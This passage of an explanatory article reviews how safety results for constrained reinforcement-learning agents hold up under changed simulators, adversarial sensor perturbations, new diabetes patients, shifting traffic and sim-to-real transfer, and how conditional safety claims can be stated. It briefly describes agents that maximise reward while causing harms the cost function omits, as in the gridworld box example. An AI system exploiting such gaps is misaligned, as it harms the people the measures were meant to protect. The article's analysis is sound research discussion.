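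Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter simulation steps, and suggest that shorter episodes may make training easier. Step length can also affect the score directly, because when cost is counted per step, shorter steps add more cost for the same time in violation. In CRAX, for example, the Point robot has a control step of 0.008 seconds and the Ant robot has one of 0.05 seconds. If each step outside the boundary costs 1, a limit of 25 allows Point 0.2 seconds outside and Ant 1.25 seconds.

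The Circle results show that a statement such as "this algorithm is safe on the Circle task" is incomplete without the name of the simulator. They do not show that a policy from one simulator fails in the other, because Liu and colleagues trained separate agents on separate data.

The "safety transfer" experiment in the CRAX paper's appendix also involves retraining. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents to ignore cost for the first half of training, then switched to a constrained algorithm on the same task. On Walker Pathway, these agents made better use of their cost allowance than agents trained under the constraint from the start. On Reacher Reach, where a robot arm must avoid hazards on a work surface, every method except FOCOPS ended above the cost limit, which shows that further training does not always remove unsafe habits.

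The main results in CRAX come from agents tested at the level where they trained, but CRAX could easily support a transfer test. The first level of its goal task has 12 hazard zones, and the third adds eight solid obstacles. A researcher could train an agent at the first level and test the finished policy at the third.

### False sensor readings

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which shares five authors with the later DSRL, tested finished policies under changed conditions. It trained agents with PPO-Lagrangian on running and circling tasks, then falsified their observations while leaving the robot's true state unchanged. Each number in the observation could be off by at most 0.05 for the car, or 0.025 for the drone and the four-legged Ant.

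The experiments compared several ways to choose the false observation. A maximum-cost attack picks the observation that leads the agent to the action with the highest estimated future cost. A maximum-reward attack does the same for reward. The table gives the average cost per episode, over 50 episodes for each of five training runs. Its last two columns show agents trained under maximum-cost attacks.

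| Task | Cost without attack | Cost under maximum-cost attack | Cost under maximum-reward attack | Cost under maximum-reward attack, after training with attacks | Reward lost through this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 184 | 184 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 79 | 79 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 66 | 121 | 5.3 | 12% |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 39 | 89 | 9.0 | 40% |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 24 | 20 | 11.2 | 56% |
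| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 67 | 81 | 9.0 | 35% |

Without an attack, all six averages were below 5. Under the maximum-reward attack, five of them were near or above 80. DSRL later used limits from 10 to 40 for tasks from the same simulator.

An attacker who tricks a near-optimal agent into earning more reward also makes it unsafe. The best safe policy earns, by definition, the highest reward possible within the limit, so a policy that earns more must break the limit. The attack is hard to notice. On Car-Run, it raised the average reward from 561 to 625, so an operator who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement.

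Liu and colleagues also prove that, where reward and safety conflict and the class of policies is broad enough, the best safe policy uses its entire cost allowance on average. Such a policy has no margin for error. But a margin on the average cost is not enough to protect an agent, since the car's cost on Car-Run was close to zero before the attack.

They also derive an upper bound on the cost under attack. It equals the cost limit plus a term that grows with how far the attack shifts the readings and how sharply the policy reacts to changes in them. This supports training smoother policies, but the bound can be too loose to use. With a discount factor of 0.99, readings off by 0.025, a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a policy sensitivity (Lipschitz constant) of 1, the extra term exceeds 5,000, although the discounted cost can never exceed 100.

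Training under attack reduced the cost considerably, but the agents earned 10% to 56% less reward in ordinary conditions. Training with random noise instead worked poorly. On Car-Run, agents trained this way still had a cost of 184 under both attacks.

These attacks are a worst case. The attacker uses the policy and estimates of future cost and reward to choose the most harmful reading at each step, whereas ordinary sensor faults, such as dust on a lens, are not chosen to cause harm. The experiment measures how much harm errors of a given size can cause. Measuring how much they usually cause would require a test with realistic sensor faults.

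### New patients and longer episodes

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests agents under a change that would arise in a product's ordinary use. The agents recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. For each type of diabetes and age group, Kwon, Lamp and Feng trained eight constrained algorithms on a single patient in one-day episodes, then tested the policies on other patients for seven days without retraining. The patients differ in traits that the agent cannot observe, such as insulin sensitivity.

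Kwon and colleagues judged the agents by clinical measures. Time in range is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, and the risk index rises when glucose is dangerously low or high. The safety targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
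|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients but missed both on the new ones. The eighth, PCPO, missed both targets on both groups. This is the most direct evidence here that a pass can fail to hold outside the evaluated task, because the policies stayed fixed and the new patients were not chosen to be difficult.

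The table reports clinical measures, so it does not show how many agents would have crossed a cost limit. The comparison also does not separate the effect of new patients from the effect of longer episodes. Training on only one patient also makes the test hard, and agents trained on fifty might have coped better with a new one.

Kwon and colleagues recovered part of the loss with a shield, a program that checks the agent's recommendations before the patient receives them. It predicts how glucose would change after each candidate recommendation and makes the dangerous ones less likely. For type 2 patients with an insulin pump, the shield raised the time in range by about 14 percentage points for both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. For type 1 patients, the average gain over all eight algorithms was about 4.5 points, and two did not gain.

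They also prove a guarantee for recommendations the shield permits. The shield acts when predicted glucose is below 80, not 70, which leaves a margin of 10 for prediction error. If the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 in at most 1% of cases, a permitted recommendation has at least a 99% probability of keeping glucose above 70 throughout the forecast period. But a week contains 84 two-hour periods. If each had an independent 1% chance of failure, the patient would have only a 43% chance of a week without failure.

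The guarantee also depends on how well the predictor works for a new patient. Kwon and colleagues note that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate its forecasts. The shield therefore replaces the need for a new patient to resemble the training patient with a need for accurate forecasts, which may be easier to meet.

### Changing traffic

Tomashevskiy tested his runtime controller, which replaces actions that use too much of the remaining safety budget, in four simulated driving tasks. Each task had four regimes, from stationary traffic to traffic whose density and behaviour changed greatly. Averaged over tasks and regimes, the collision rate was 0.0822 without the controller and 0.0069 with it.

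This is good evidence for the controller, but it cannot show whether a passing agent would have failed when the traffic changed, because the policy without the controller was trained only for reward and the averages combine results from the stationary regime with those from the other three.

On the racetrack task, the collision rate without the controller varied widely across the four regimes, with a mean of 0.0863 and a standard deviation of 0.0672. With that mean and standard deviation, the highest of the four rates must be at least 0.12 and the lowest at most 0.053. The rate in one regime was therefore more than double the rate in another, and an evaluator who tested only one regime could have reported either rate.

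*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a formula for the effect of such changes:

P(unsafe state) ≤ baseline probability + L × size of the change

The baseline is the probability under the original conditions, and L measures how sensitive safety is to a change in those conditions. If the baseline is 1%, L is 0.1 and traffic conditions shift by 0.5 on the chosen scale, the probability is at most 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%.

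The formula assumes that the environment's behaviour and the safety cost vary smoothly with conditions, which can be a strong assumption. The braking robot, for example, stays out of the zone as long as it can decelerate at 1.33 metres per second squared or more. Just below that value it crosses the edge on every approach, so a tiny change in the floor takes it from no violations to several per episode. L would have to be very large to cover this jump, and the bound would then give little information about larger changes. An evaluator who doesn't know where such thresholds are has to test many values to find them.

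### From simulation to a physical robot

A physical robot never behaves exactly like its simulated model. A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers train the agent in many versions of the simulator with different friction, mass or motor strength, hoping the real robot will resemble one of them.

*SPiDR* (2025), a method for transferring safe policies from simulation to real robots, starts from the observation that training on many simulated versions of a robot does not guarantee safety, because the usual constraint applies only to the average cost over all the versions. Suppose a policy has average costs of 5, 10 and 45 in three versions. The mean is 20, which satisfies a limit of 25, but if the real robot resembles the third version, the policy's normalised cost on it would be about 1.8.

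The paper proves a bound of this form:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + penalty for mismatch

The penalty depends on how far the simulated movements differ from the real ones in the situations the policy visits, so two policies with the same simulated cost can pose different risks. A policy that drives slowly over open floor may stay where the simulator is accurate, while one that skids round corners relies on the physics that is hardest to simulate.

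A developer could also use the bound to allow for the difference. If the penalty is 10 and the real robot must stay within 25, the simulated cost must be at most 15, which is a normalised cost of 0.6. However, it is difficult to estimate the penalty before the robot has run in the real world. An estimate that is too low could let an unsafe policy pass, and one that is too high may rule out every useful policy.

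Pedestrians and other road users are another source of mismatch. *When Environments Shift* (2026) considers a robot that plans its path around people or vehicles whose movements it has to predict. Developers can estimate the usual size of the prediction errors from recorded movements and add a safety margin to match. If people move differently where the robot is deployed, the margin may be too small, and the original guarantee no longer applies.

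### Harms that the cost function leaves out

Even under changed conditions, these tests can detect only harms that someone measures. If the cost function omits a harm, such as the knocked-over vase on PointGoal1, they will not record it. This problem is separate from giving a recorded violation too little weight.

In CRAX's Push task, a robot pushes a block to a goal among hazards. Only contact between the robot and a hazard has a cost, so the robot could push the block through every hazard zone and still incur zero cost. In the Reach task, the simulator checks a set of points along the robot's arm, so it could miss a small enough overlap with a hazard between two of those points. Neither omission matters in a simulator, but the first would matter a great deal in a warehouse where the block is a crate of glassware and the hazard is a furnace.

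*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) is an early demonstration of the general problem in a set of small two-dimensional worlds. The agent sees a reward, but the evaluators score it with a hidden performance function. In one world, a box stands between the agent and its goal, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never move it again. The performance function penalises this, but the reward does not. An agent that maximises its reward therefore scores badly on the performance function.

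Most constrained benchmarks use the same cost function to train an agent and to judge whether it is safe. If that function omits something, the score won't reveal the omission, but a measure that isn't used in training can. The clinical measures in the diabetes study serve this purpose, since Kwon and colleagues did not train the agents on them directly. An agent could improve on one of these measures and get worse on another, which a single score would not have shown. For type 2 patients without a pump, the shield raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 4.5 percentage points but also made glucose levels more variable, which is itself a health risk.

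A more cautious cost function can help with the related problem of datasets that contain few or no violations, from which an algorithm cannot learn what a violation looks like. Xue and colleagues give a large language model a written description of the task and its safety rule, and ask it for a cost function that also counts states close to a violation. They then check that this function recognises every violation in a small set of recorded examples and does not flag too many safe states. The method supplies missing examples of a known rule, so if the written rule does not cover the block, the new cost function will probably not protect it either.

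A hidden measure has a weaker form of the same limitation, because people have to think of the harms it should include. It helps if someone other than the cost function's author writes it, ideally someone who knows the workplace. Watching recordings of episodes can also reveal harms that no one had listed, such as a robot keeping its cost at zero by parking in front of a fire exit.

### What a conditional claim has to state

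Benchmark designers can reply that no finite test covers every floor, sensor fault or patient an agent might meet in deployment, so a benchmark cannot fairly be blamed for omitting some. Fixed conditions also make scores comparable. If every laboratory tested its agents on a different floor, nobody could tell whether a lower cost came from a better algorithm or from a floor with better grip.

The reply is right about what a benchmark can do, and it is a good reason to keep a standard test. It also means that the word "safe" needs a list of conditions attached to it when someone uses a score to argue for deployment. For the robot among hazards, a claim with its conditions might read as follows:

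- **Policy and task:** one named policy, tested in 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with steps of 0.02 seconds.
- **Layouts:** 8 to 12 hazard zones, with the robot starting at least 1 metre from the nearest one.
- **Floor and sensors:** deceleration between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second squared, and distance readings accurate to within 5 centimetres.
- **Cost:** 1 for each step in a hazard zone. Contact with people, damage to objects and blocked exits are not included.
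- **Result:** an average cost of 14 against a limit of 25, and of 22 on the most slippery floor in the range.

The last figure is included because an average over all floors could hide a failure on one of them. The buyer can use the list of uncounted harms to see what to check by other means.

Testing whether a pass holds under changed conditions takes more work than producing a single score, but in simulation the extra computing can be modest. Five floors, five levels of sensor error and four types of layout give 100 combinations. At CRAX's top speed, simulating 1,000 episodes of each would take less than two minutes. Deciding which conditions to vary, and over what range, takes longer and requires knowledge of where the robot will work.

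The user must also be able to check that the conditions hold. A warehouse manager can measure a floor's grip and keep the robot off newly polished floors. It is harder to check a claim that an insulin adviser is safe for patients within a certain range of insulin sensitivity, because the agent cannot observe that trait. A doctor would have to estimate a patient's sensitivity before relying on the claim, and again if the patient's condition changed.
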